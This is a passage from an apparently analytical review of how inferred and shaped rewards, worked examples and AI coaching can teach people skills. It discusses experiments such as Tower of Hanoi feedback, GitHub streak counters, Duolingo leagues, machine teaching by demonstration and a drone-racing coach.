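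*Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (2021) uses an example to-do list with three goals. Goal A is worth 1,000 and has an early deadline, goal B is worth 500 and can wait, and goal C is worth 5,000 but can't be finished in time. The recommended order is all of A's tasks, then B's, then time off. Someone who ranked the goals by value would start with C and earn nothing for that work.

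### What the learner keeps

Rucker and colleagues, who designed the target-touching game, disagree with Lieder's group about who should do the planning. Rucker's group chose features that would help keep a value function out of the inferred reward, so players had to work out for themselves how to collect the points. Lieder and Griffiths describe their method as "solving people's planning problems for them" and compare it to a prosthesis.

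The experiments favour Lieder and Griffiths' optimal points if the aim is good performance while the points are on the screen. With these points, players typically made a gain instead of a loss, and the second experiment repeated the main result with new players. But the gains in the target game were small and inconsistent.

Neither side has shown much about teaching, which is a different aim. Rucker and colleagues' players saw the inferred reward only in their last game. In the flight game, choices improved with practice in several cities, but players could still see the points. Lieder's group worried that relying on such points might make people plan less afterwards. A preliminary follow-up suggested no such harm when the points disappeared and the map stayed the same, but the group had not studied what happens on a different map.

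There is reason to expect trouble there, because the optimal points leave out information that a player would need to make a new plan. The original map shows that the flight from Smithsville to Jonesville earns 140, which is the only reason to make the loop. On the altered map, that flight shows a gain of 2, like the best flight from every other city. If the airline cancels the flight from Williamsville to Bakersville, a player with the original fares can find another loop, through Clarksville, that also earns 10. But the altered map still shows 2 for flying from Jonesville to Williamsville and −5 for flying to Clarksville, so a player using it flies to Williamsville, where the next flight has been cancelled.

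The optimal points resemble a policy, because a player who picks the highest number in each city is following a list of instructions, and somebody had to work out the best policy before calculating the numbers. Unlike a bare list, they also show how much each mistake matters. The wrong flight from Clarksville is only 2 points worse than the right one, but the wrong flight from Smithsville is 78 points worse. A player who can't concentrate on every decision could use this to decide where to be careful.

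The points on the essay tasks had another function, which was to motivate participants who already knew the policy but weren't following it. They would have learned nothing from a list of instructions. If a learner's problem is motivation, it may not matter much whether the points amount to a policy.

ExpRD's sparser rewards may be a compromise for someone who has to learn to plan. A reward at a few landmarks leaves short stretches for the learner to work out, and a teacher could remove landmarks as the learner gets better at looking ahead. In the flight game, the distance-based points left players two or three flights to plan, and the median player still lost money, though much less than without help. The experiment didn't measure whether those players learned more about planning than the ones who had no planning to do.

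### Starting from an inferred reward

The researchers didn't have to infer the reward in any of these studies, because they set the flight prices and bonuses themselves, and users of the longer to-do lists enter their own values. Nobody appears to have inferred a reward from an expert, calculated optimal points from it and tested those points on people. Rucker and colleagues inferred rewards but didn't shape them with a value function, and Lieder's group used value functions without inferring the reward.

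Combining the two would be straightforward when the transition probabilities are known. A program could infer a reward, solve for its optimal values and add the pseudo-rewards. The result wouldn't even depend on which shaped version of the reward the inference returned. Suppose it returned R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of R. The optimal value of each state would then be V\*(s) − Φ(s), and adding the pseudo-rewards based on these values gives

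R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V\*(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V\*(s) − Φ(s)] = R + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

Every Φ cancels, so the free number in each state, which simplicity penalties and similar methods are meant to determine, has no effect on the points that the learner sees. If the expert follows the entropy formula and the entropy bonus is small, a program could skip the inference, because the logarithm of the expert's policy gives nearly the same points.

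The inferred reward becomes useful when the learner's surroundings differ from the expert's. If someone opens the corridor's left-hand wall, a program can calculate correct new points from the goal reward but not from the advantage reward, which still contains the old corridor's values. Φ doesn't cancel here, and the program needs a reward that separates what the expert wanted from the route they took.

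## How people interpret points and feedback

Any method for calculating points for a person relies on an assumption about how the person will use them. Reinforcement learning algorithms add up points over time and search for the behaviour that collects the most. A person may do the same, or may take each point as praise or criticism of the last move, so the same reward can lead two people to behave differently.

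### The Tower of Hanoi with and without feedback

Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2023), in *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making*, studied how people use feedback in the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until they match a target arrangement. Four disks can be arranged in 81 ways and five in 243. Each participant tried ten four-disk puzzles and then five five-disk puzzles, and could use up to about one and a half times the minimum number of moves.

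Feedback on the four-disk puzzles differed across five groups of 20 people. In one group, a message after each move read "good move +2" if the move brought the player closer to the target and "bad move −2" if it took the player further away. Gupta and colleagues produced these messages by giving the target a reward of 1 and every other arrangement 0, solving for the optimal value function, and checking whether each move raised or lowered the value. A second group could request the message by giving up one point. A third group saw an intermediate arrangement to aim for first, worth 5 points, and a fourth got both this goal and the messages. The fifth group received no feedback, and no group received feedback on the five-disk puzzles.

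| Feedback on the four-disk puzzles | Four-disk puzzles solved | Five-disk puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 28% |
| Message after every move | 91.5% | 41% |
| Message on request, for one point | 62% | 35% |
| Intermediate goal | 52.5% | 22% |
| Intermediate goal and message after every move | 94% | 54% |

The last column is the important one for teaching because it shows how players did on a harder puzzle without points. In the target game and the flight game, researchers measured performance while the points were on the screen. Here, players who had trained with messages still did better without points than those who had trained with nothing (p = .039 for messages alone and .0007 for messages with a goal).

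The evidence for this transfer is weaker than the p-values imply. Gupta and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁷ on the four-disk puzzles, which suggests that their tests counted every puzzle as an independent observation, although each person solved several. They also had no group that was simply shown the best move. Players have only two or three possible moves at any point, so telling them a move is bad comes close to telling them which move to make.

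The group given only intermediate goals solved slightly fewer puzzles than the group with no feedback. Gupta and colleagues suggest that having two targets confused people. Distance may also have mattered, because the intermediate arrangement was seven moves from the start and most beginners cannot plan that far ahead. A designer who puts rewards at a few landmarks, as ExpRD does, would have to place them less than seven moves apart.

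Gupta and colleagues also applied IRL to the players, with an L1 penalty to keep the inferred rewards sparse. The rewards for players with feedback were more concentrated in the part of the puzzle that contained the target. This mostly reflected how often each group succeeded, since the difference shrank when the analysis included only successful attempts.

### Four models of what the feedback meant to players

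To find out how players used the messages, Gupta and colleagues compared four models on 200 attempts from the group that had messages but no intermediate goal. All four assume that a player in state s chooses move a with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q is the player's estimate of the move's long-run value. H is the feedback, and k is a fitted weight.

| What the player does with the feedback | Formula | Average AIC, rewards in 8 states | Average AIC, rewards in all 81 states |
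|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Q unchanged | 39.1 | 27.0 |
| Adds it to the long-run estimate | Q′ = Q + kH | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| Adds it to the immediate reward, then plans | r′ = r + kH | 39.1 | 27.0 |
| Uses nothing else | Q′ = kH | 25.0 | 25.0 |

AIC combines a model's misfit with a penalty for each fitted parameter, so lower scores are better. The averages are over six groups of attempts with targets in different places. Adding the feedback to the long-run estimate gives the best average in both columns. When rewards can be anywhere, the one-parameter model in the last row has the best BIC, a similar score with a larger penalty per parameter. Gupta and colleagues conclude that people read feedback as a sign of long-run success rather than as an immediate reward.

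The shaping theorem made the immediate-payoff model unlikely to do well in this comparison. The messages award 2 points for each move closer to the target and subtract 2 for each move away. Apart from discounting, this is a shaping reward whose potential is minus twice the distance to the target. In any solved puzzle, the number of moves closer minus the number of moves away equals the starting distance, so every solution earns the same total from the messages. Someone who treated the points as rewards and planned far ahead would therefore play as if the messages awarded no points. The scores fit this explanation, since in 11 of 12 comparisons the immediate-payoff model did worse than the model that ignores feedback by almost exactly the penalty for its one extra parameter.

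The players responded to the messages, so they weren't far-sighted collectors of points, but they could have been short-sighted ones. A player who treats +2 as points to collect and looks only one move ahead behaves as the last row describes. Gupta and colleagues note that their preferred model can't be told apart from one in which feedback influences the choice of move without changing what the player believes about its value. Players also learned how to read the number from the words "good move", and a bare "+2" might have had a different effect.

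### When the learner plans with a long-run score

If people read points as a judgement of an action's long-run value, a designer might display long-run values, but these would mislead anyone who also planned ahead, because that person would count future rewards twice. In the corridor, the action values are 1 for leaving from cell 4, 0.81 for stepping back to cell 3, and 0.9 for returning to cell 4. A learner who adds these up with discounting gets 1 by leaving and about 8.5 by moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever.

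A learner who interprets the sparse goal reward as a judgment of each move makes the opposite mistake and concludes from the zeros in cells 1 to 3 that the direction doesn't matter.

| Points shown in the corridor | Learner who adds up future points | Learner who takes points as a verdict on each move |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | Walks to the exit | Has no guidance in cells 1 to 3 |
| Action values | Shuttles forever | Walks to the exit |
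| 1 point for every step right | Shuttles forever | Walks to the exit |
| Advantage reward | Walks to the exit | Walks to the exit |

The advantage reward works for both learners because its best moves leave nothing in the future to count twice.

### Rewards as messages

People who give rewards also seem to expect the learner to take them as judgements of its actions. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through the garden. Each dog made a single move on a 3 × 3 grid, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

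Ho and colleagues looked for positive reward cycles, which are loops that bring the dog back to where it started with a net gain. The third row of the corridor table contains one. A dog that wants treats will go round the loop instead of entering the house, but one trying to work out what its owner means will learn the path. They therefore reasoned that teachers who think of rewards as incentives should avoid these cycles.

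Of the 39 participants, 36 produced at least one positive cycle, a loop of moves for which the feedback was rewarding overall. The researchers had asked participants whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing, and used each person's answers to decide which longer loops counted as positive. One six-move loop through the garden earned an average of 1.20 points, where the largest single reward was 1. Changing how the feedback was labelled made no detectable difference. Cycles appeared for 36 of 40 people who could give only physical rewards and punishments, and for 35 of 40 who could give only praise and scolding.

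About 15 of these people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. A learner can infer from this second kind of feedback where it may walk, but not which way to go. Ho and colleagues found the same general bias in later experiments in which the dogs improved with training or learned from the feedback.

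These participants were teachers, so the results are only indirect evidence about learners. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* studies something closer to the learner's perspective. In its experiments, people looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones.

For IRL, this means a person's own points may be a poor reward function. An algorithm that maximises the teacher's treats could learn to walk in circles, even though the teacher has communicated the path clearly.

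### Losing points

Rucker and colleagues removed negative points from the target game because of loss aversion. We can write loss aversion as a factor κ > 1 that multiplies every negative reward. To a player with κ = 2, the best loop in the flight game, which makes a profit of 10, feels like a loss of 120. Loss aversion is less of a problem for the advantage reward, because a larger κ only makes mistakes look worse.

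The size of κ for points on a screen is uncertain. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, people seldom gave up one point for feedback, although they lost 10 points for each wasted move. Loss aversion could explain this, but they may also have doubted that the feedback was worth having. Ho and colleagues' participants showed no clear sign of loss aversion when they judged on behalf of a dog. Sixteen thought the dog would prefer a shock followed by a biscuit to nothing, and 16 thought it would prefer nothing.

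A designer who wants to avoid losses altogether can require every reward to be at least 0. The obvious ways to achieve this fail in the corridor. Raising negative values to 0 turns the advantage reward into eight zeros, and adding a constant to every move can make it worthwhile to stay inside forever. Shaping can do better. If we start with the goal reward and choose potentials of −1, −0.9, −0.81 and −0.729 for cells 1 to 4, and 0 for cell 5, the result is:

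| Cell | Reward for stepping right | Reward for stepping left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.171 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.729 | 0 |

No move loses points, moving right has the higher number in every cell, and the shaping theorem guarantees that a learner who plans ahead will also walk to the exit. The remaining flaw is that bumping into the wall earns 0.1. Someone who compares the two numbers in cell 1 will still go right, but someone who sees points only after moving might take the 0.1 as approval.

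### Testing whether people understand a reward

People have to understand a reward before they can act on it. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah proposed ways to test whether they do in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). The tests were meant for people who teach robots and need to see what the robot has misunderstood, but they could also be used with a learner who is shown an expert's reward.

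In one test, people rank the features of a reward by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons that the person's ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons across both rankings. If the true order is A, B, C and the person answers A, C, B, the rankings share two of four distinct comparisons, so the score is 0.5.

Another test asks for the best course of action and compares its total reward with the best and worst possible totals:

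score = 1 − (best total − person's total) / (best total − worst total)

In the corridor, someone who bumps into the wall once before walking from cell 1 to the exit earns 0.656 instead of 0.729. The worst possible total is 0, so the score is 0.9.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tried four such measures on people and found that they fell into two groups. One group measures whether a person knows what is rewarded, and the other measures whether the person can work out how to get it. A chess beginner who knows that checkmate wins would do well on the first group and badly on the second. A teaching display needs to help learners do well on both if they are to cope with a new situation.

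The experiments that followed the 2021 proposal compared several ways of explaining a reward. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), rewards with more features led to higher mental workload and poorer understanding. Showing people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective method and were associated with a lower workload in complex settings. Sanneman adds that the abstraction has to suit the task and the person.

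### Limits of attention

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, turn the limits of attention into a penalty. Their method replaces the detailed features X of a reward with a smaller set of groups Z, chosen to maximise

I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

Y is the reward, and I(Y; Z) is how many bits of information the groups give about it. I(X; Z), which the researchers call the complexity of an explanation, is how many bits the groups keep about the original features. A larger β produces fewer, coarser groups. The researchers also measure an explanation's distortion, the average squared error when someone predicts the reward from the groups.

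In the corridor, the advantage reward takes five values. If all eight moves are equally common, its complexity is 2 bits. Merging the four left moves into one group with their average reward gives the rule "lose 0.147 for stepping left". It has a complexity of 1 bit, a distortion of about 0.001, and the same best policy. The rule doesn't show how much worse a mistake is near the exit than near the wall.

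To check whether these quantities match people's experience, Sanneman and colleagues showed participants coloured maps of the rewards on a 5 × 5 grid, divided into one to eight regions. In one grid the reward fell steadily with distance from a single square, and in the other it was random. Participants ranked squares, drew the best path they could find and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. These are the correlations for the 45 people in the analysis:

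| Relationship | Steady grid | Random grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and correct ranking | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Distortion and quality of path | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.53 |

The correlations with ranking partly follow from how the maps were made. Some maps grouped squares by column regardless of their reward, for example, so nobody could have ranked the squares correctly from them. The path result is more informative, because participants had to plan a path as well as read the map. In a second task, where the reward depended on the colours of samples and the maps were harder to read, distortion still predicted how well people ranked the features, but not how well they chose a path. An explanation can therefore keep the right information and still be hard to act on because of how it looks.

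### When points replace the aim

Points can also motivate people too strongly. User profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, used to show the user's current and longest runs of consecutive days with a contribution. GitHub removed both counters without warning on 19 May 2016. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the removal.

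| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of 14 days or more that went on to exceed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with only one contribution, within streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, developers with streaks of 20 days or more | 24.3% | 24.0% |

A day with one contribution extended the streak counter as much as a day with twenty. The researchers infer that some developers had been making token contributions to maintain their streaks, and working on days when they would otherwise have rested. The change at weekends was small, and the researchers didn't measure the quality of the code. They also had no comparison group that kept its counters, but one of the largest drops in streaks in three years came right after the counters were removed, so the removal is a likely cause.

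After the counter was removed, the target was still enough to keep many developers going in a challenge to write code for 100 days in a row. Many of those who reached 100 days stopped almost at once, which suggests the target also determined when they quit.

Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022), in *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, studied the language-learning app Duolingo, which awards experience points, streaks and places in weekly leagues. They analysed 30,618 forum comments and interviewed 15 people who had misused these features. One interviewee spent nights collecting points and came to see real learning as an obstacle. A forum user said their brother quit the app after losing a 110-day streak. Another complained of being demoted from the top league after earning 800 points in a week, although the app called a daily goal of 50 points "extreme". Some users suspected that the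 leagues were designed to exploit people's reluctance to lose what they had earned.

Hadi Mogavi and colleagues searched the forum for words such as "cheat" and "harmful" and chose interviewees who had misused the app, so their study can't show how common these problems are, but it does show how they arise. The app rewards completed lessons, so users can collect points by repeating easy ones without learning much, just as a dog can collect rewards by repeating a positive reward cycle.

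Rewards that don't depend on particular actions seem to carry less of this risk, but they may not teach anything. Ozaslan, Sadraddini and Marti (2026), in *Gamification Box*, asked 118 people to memorise nonsense syllables in three one-minute sessions. During the breaks, half watched a video of their choice and the rest watched a public service advertisement. Those who chose their video enjoyed the task more (3.90 against 3.45 on a five-point scale), but the two groups remembered about the same number of syllables. The whole task took five minutes, which is too short to show whether enjoyment would keep people practising.

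### What a constraint can cover

An IRL algorithm can take some of these findings into account when it chooses a reward, but others depend on the screen, the wording or the rules around the points.

| Finding | Possible constraint on the reward | Left to presentation |
|---|---|---|
| People may take points as verdicts | The expert's move earns the most immediate points in every state | Labels such as "good move", and whether points appear before or after the choice |
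| People may add points up and plan | The expert's policy is optimal for the reward | Whether points appear separately from the task's own payoff or combined with it |
| Losses may feel larger than gains | No reward is below 0, or below some limit | Fees, demotions and streaks that reset |
| Attention is limited | A penalty on bits, or a cap on the number of different values | Maps, colours and grouping |
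| Points can displace the aim | The best policy for the points is also best for the aim | Leagues, public counters and comparisons with friends |

The constraints in the first two rows are linear inequalities when the expert's policy and the transition probabilities are known, so a solver can impose them together. Requiring that no reward is negative keeps the problem linear, and the corridor has a solution that satisfies all three constraints. The limit on the number of different reward values is harder to impose, because the solver also has to determine which moves should share a value.

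The constraint in the last row protects only what the designer has put in the model. GitHub's counters recorded whether a developer had contributed on a given day, but not how good the contribution was. If a task's states leave out the quality of the work, any reward defined on those states will treat good and bad work alike, whatever penalty the algorithm uses to choose among rewards.

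## Teaching by demonstration or coaching instead of by reward

Finding a reward that people can read, plan with and interpret correctly is hard work, and it is worth doing only if people need a reward to learn from. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. People who are learning a skill need feedback on what they do.
2. An expert's policy supplies only the right action in each situation.
3. A reward lets learners judge actions and situations that nobody has shown them.
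4. Teaching a skill therefore requires a reward.

The first step is plausible, and the Tower of Hanoi players who learned from a message after each move are evidence for it. The second is true, but a teacher who knows the right action can use it to give feedback. For example, "You stepped left, and the expert steps right here" corrects a learner in the corridor without any reward. The third step assumes that the learner can plan with the reward. Even if the learner can, displaying the reward may be unnecessary, because a learner might work it out from examples or learn to handle new situations without it.

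### Examples that reveal a reward

People who watch an expert often infer what the expert wants, much as an IRL algorithm does. A teacher can use this by choosing examples carefully. In the corridor, a viewer who sees the expert step right in every cell can't tell whether the expert wants to reach cell 5 or just dislikes stepping left. If the teacher opens the left-hand wall and the expert takes the shortcut from cell 1 to cell 5, the viewer can rule out a dislike of stepping left.

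Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, applied this idea to a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward was a weighted sum of five features, such as its distance from another car and how sharply it accelerated. On an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike, so viewers need to see situations in which the two would differ. Huang and colleagues model the viewer as someone who assigns a probability to every candidate set of weights θ and updates it after each example:

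P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

Their program searches 21,216 traffic situations and repeatedly picks the one that most raises the probability of the true weights.

The program's choices depend on how P(example | θ) models people. For a viewer who does exact IRL, this probability is 1 if the car's path is the best possible under θ and 0 otherwise. One example was enough to teach such a viewer, because the program found a situation in which every wrong θ would have led to at least a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried five approximate models of the viewer. In the most successful one, the viewer rejects θ only if the path predicted from θ is far enough, on average, from the path the car took.

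Huang and colleagues tested the examples on 191 people, who then saw six new situations and chose which of four paths the car would take. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted towards their score if they were right and against it if they were wrong. People who saw the examples from the best approximate model scored higher than those who saw the single example from exact IRL (p = .025). However, the researchers had used the same answers to pick this model as the best of five, so the p-value is too favourable. People who saw the model's examples also didn't score significantly higher than another 33 people who saw eight random situations (p = .23).

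People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. None of the models had predicted this. These people did worse on the merge-behind question than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues then made the program include an example of every strategy the car uses, and tested this version, along with random examples that also covered every strategy, on 63 more people. The revised program did better than the original random examples (p = .049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), but the new random examples did not (p = .159).

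### Examples that people can follow

An example that is ideal for an algorithm may contain too much information for a person to take in. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) measured how informative an example is by the range of reward weights that would produce it, with a narrower range meaning a more informative example. In one of their games, a robot delivers a package across a grid, losing 1 point for each move and 3 for entering mud. If the robot takes two extra moves to avoid mud, a viewer can infer that entering mud loses at least 2 points.

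In the first study, 54 people watched two or three examples per game and then drew the best path in new situations. Those who saw the most informative examples drew the best path 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who saw the least informative. The difference wasn't significant, but people also rated the most informative examples as the least informative. In a second study, with 108 people and five examples per game, the appearance of the examples mattered more. People solved 45 per cent of the hard tests when the pictures were uncluttered and changed little from one example to the next, compared with 31 per cent when they were cluttered and varied.

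How much an example teaches also depends on what the viewer already expects. A viewer who has learned that the robot avoids mud may expect it to go round a wider patch too, even if this takes four extra moves. If the robot walks straight through, the viewer learns that the penalty for mud is no greater than the penalty for four extra moves. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) chose examples to contradict the viewer's likely expectations. Among 216 people, this raised the success rate on hard tests from 37 to 44 per cent but lowered it on easy ones from 90 to 83 per cent. The overall difference was not significant, and people found the surprising examples more tiring.

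In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, the same group (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) then adapted the examples to each viewer's answers instead of fixing them in advance. The program tested viewers after each short lesson. If a viewer answered wrongly, it showed the right answer, an example aimed at that mistake and further tests. It also updated its estimate of what the viewer believed about the reward.

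Regret is how much less reward a person's path earns than the best path. Across two games, average regret was 0.24 with this method and 0.42 with examples fixed in advance (p = .027), although both groups typically saw the same number of examples and tests. Most of the improvement came from the harder game, in which the player must decide whether a skateboard is worth a detour. A third group, which received tests and corrections but no extra examples, averaged 0.29, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

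### Whether viewers really infer the reward

All these methods need a reward to choose the examples, but it's less clear that viewers learn one. In the 2021 studies, some participants described weighing the rules of the game, while others described memorising patterns and matching them. In *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) asked people who had finished the closed-loop lessons to guess the reward weights. Of 68 people, 28 got the signs wrong in the delivery game and 31 in the skateboard game. Many apparently couldn't say which features were good and which were bad, although the group as a whole chose fairly good paths.

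If nobody sees the reward, it has to produce visibly different behaviour from alternative rewards in a few situations that people can follow. A reward with two features could fail this test if the trade-off between them affected only rare or barely noticeable choices. The readability of the reward's numbers doesn't matter much, and it doesn't matter if a viewer gets the overall scale of the weights wrong.

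The problem of choosing features remains. Lee's group told participants which features mattered and left them to infer only the weights. Learners who also had to discover the features would presumably need more examples, or an explanation in words.

### Showing the weights outright

Lee's thesis also directly compares showing people a reward with teaching them by example. One group saw the reward weights as a bar chart with numbers, which stayed on the screen during the tests. Another had the closed-loop lessons, and a third had both. Each group had 68 people.

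| Measure | Weights only | Lessons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, delivery game | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Regret, skateboard game | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Own rating of understanding (out of 5) | 4.21 | 3.65 | 4.19 |

For scale, one needless trip through mud in the delivery game lowers the reward by about 0.64. People who saw only the weights thought they understood the game better than those who had only the lessons, but they chose much worse paths in the skateboard game. Lee points out that such learners might stop studying too early. Adding the weights to the lessons made people feel they understood more but didn't significantly reduce their regret.

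This is evidence against the idea that people need to see a reward, but the comparison was uneven. The weights-only group went straight from the chart to the final tests, while the others typically had 11 examples and practice tests in the delivery game and 22 in the skateboard game. Some of the difference may come from practice. Lee's combined results also list five groups for two studies of three groups each, so the lessons-only group appears to be the same 68 people as in the earlier closed-loop study.

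The chart also showed only one kind of reward. Like the goal reward in the corridor, the weights describe what is valuable, and the learner still has to plan how to get it. Lee didn't test showing points for each available move, as in optimal gamification, which would have removed most of that planning.

By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* found that showing the reward directly worked well. Lee notes that the study took its examples from situations where the best and worst actions differed most in value, without adapting them to the viewer or adding remedial lessons. Lee also suggests that weights alone become less useful as a task gets more complex. The skateboard game fits this explanation, because the value of fetching the board depends on both the distance to it and the distance from there to the goal.

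### A coach that works from an expert policy

A coach can respond to the learner's own mistakes without showing examples chosen to reveal a reward. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for drone racing in a simulator. The pilot steers through 12 gates while watching the view from the drone's camera. The coach combines the pilot's command with that of an expert policy:

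executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × pilot's command

At λ = 0 the pilot flies alone, and at λ = 1 the expert takes over. The coach sets λ separately for turning and banking, and adjusts it based on the drone's position and the pilot's estimated skill.

It learned when to help by practising on simulated pilots. Each had a skill level θ between 0 and 1, and less skilled pilots strayed further from the expert's commands. Each success or failure had some probability of raising a pilot's skill. Wang and colleagues assumed that beginners gain most from successes and that skilled pilots learn more from mistakes than beginners do. They varied the details of these assumptions during training, but didn't fit them to data from real learners.

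Ideally, the coach would maximise how well the pilot would fly if the coaching stopped at that moment. Calculating this takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues rewarded the coach for increases in θ instead. A coach that only prevented crashes would do poorly by this standard if pilots needed some crashes to improve. With real pilots, the program estimates skill at each gate from how long they take to get through it.

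The study had 33 participants, nearly all with little or no experience flying drones. They flew two laps alone, then 15 laps with a coach, then two more laps alone. The simulator controlled thrust and pitch throughout, so participants only had to steer. One group had the adaptive coach, another had help that faded on a fixed schedule, and a third had a copilot that intervened as little as possible. All three groups saw a bar comparing their command with the expert's and heard spoken advice such as "yaw slightly left".

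| Coach | Change in lap time | p | Change in failures per lap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | −27.9% | .005 | −3.52 | < .001 |
| Fixed fading | −11.3% | .21 | −2.00 | .027 |
| Minimal intervention | −6.2% | .62 | −1.11 | .38 |

These p-values come from comparing each group with its own earlier laps. Wang and colleagues describe the gains over the other coaches as significant, but when they compared the groups directly, the p-values ranged from .09 to .16. The adaptive coach may well be better, and the differences were fairly large (0.60 to 0.76 standard deviations), but 11 people per group weren't enough to establish this. No group practised for 15 laps without a coach, so some of the improvement could also have come from practice alone.

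The study doesn't compare coaching with reward feedback either, because no group received points from an inferred or specially designed reward. All the groups saw their lap times, and coloured markers showed whether they had passed each gate faster than on the previous lap. The pilots therefore had a score for the task as well as a coach, and we can't tell from the results how they would have done without the score.

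Wang and colleagues also used a reward to train the expert policy. When they rewarded only success, the expert flew fast but turned in ways that beginners found hard to follow. After they added rewards for facing the next gate and penalties for excessive speed, tilt and turning, the expert flew more steadily but still efficiently. These additions serve much the same purpose as a constraint that makes a reward suitable for teaching, except that they make the expert's behaviour easier to copy, and learners don't see the reward itself.

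Spoken advice can also contain information that a score leaves out. *AIDE* (Ito, 2026) makes this point about sports coaching, where a score doesn't tell players what to fix or how. Ito's system learned from paired recordings of learners and experts, together with coaches' comments, and can comment on a learner's movements without an expert recording for comparison. In basketball, its comments were about as good as those of systems that need an expert recording every time. The test didn't measure whether players improve by following the comments.

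### The case for giving learners a reward

One argument for rewards is that they apply to behaviour the expert never showed. The drone coach's cues compare the pilot's command with the expert's, so a pilot who finds a different but equally fast line through the gates will still hear corrections. A reward for passing gates quickly would give that pilot full credit. It would also remain valid if someone moved the gates, when the old expert policy might give bad advice. But the coach's designers could use that reward to train a new expert without the pilot having to see it. Training the first expert took about eight hours on one graphics card.

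A reward can also let the learner choose their own method, which is useful if the expert's method doesn't suit the learner's body or experience. The goal reward in the corridor does this, but the advantage reward leaves the learner no more freedom than the expert's policy does.

Finally, a learner with a reward doesn't need a coach. The drone coach works only in a simulator that can take over the controls, while a learner can use a short rule such as "each move costs 1 and mud costs 3" anywhere. Points on every move are less portable because they require a computer. Freedom and portability are therefore mainly advantages of short rewards that state an aim. These rewards also require the most planning, and Lee's weights-only group, which had one, chose the worst paths.

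### What a fair comparison would measure

A head-to-head experiment would start from one expert and one task, and give every group the same amount of practice. One group would see the inferred reward as a short rule and another would see it as points on each move. A third would watch chosen examples, a fourth would have a coach, and a fifth would practise alone. A group with both the rule and the examples would show whether they work better together. The researchers would need several measurements from each person:

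- Performance before any teaching, so that they could adjust for differences between the groups. The target game showed how easily an early lead can look like an effect of the reward.
- Performance with the aid and straight after its removal. A large drop would mean that the aid had been doing the work. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), which proposes another method for coaching, cites evidence from surgery and transport that people's skills decline when they rely on AI assistance.
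- Performance some weeks later without the aid.
- Performance in a changed task, such as a corridor with a new opening or a track with different gates.
- The ability to judge unfamiliar behaviour, for example by ranking attempts that neither the expert nor the learner has made.
- The time and effort each method takes, and how well people think they have learned.

*CANINE* (2026), which studied coaching for people who use a robot guide dog, included a delayed test of this kind. Two weeks after training, five participants returned and walked both familiar and new routes. They had generally kept their skills, but the result is preliminary because so few people took part in the test.

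The comparison would also need more people than the drone study. Researchers need about 45 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between them. With 11 in each, the chance is about one in four.

The results in the changed task would best show whether learners need to see a reward. If people taught by examples or a coach adapted as well as those who saw the reward, showing it would be unnecessary for that task. If they did well only in the original task, while people who saw the reward did well in both, the experiment would support the third step of the argument. If the reward group failed, the ranking test would help show whether they had misunderstood the reward or couldn't plan with it.

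## Building the constraints into the inference

A fair test of teaching by reward would need a reward that suits people. Rucker and colleagues altered the rewards in their target-touching game by hand, and they acknowledge that after they clipped the rewards, the best policies no longer matched the expert's feature expectations. Building the alterations into the inference, as they suggested, would avoid this mismatch. In a small task with a known expert policy, this inference is a standard optimisation problem, because the conditions that make a reward fit the expert are linear, and so are most of the alterations.

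### The inequalities behind the feasible set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell characterised this set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits them with introducing the idea implicitly, before anyone studied the set itself.

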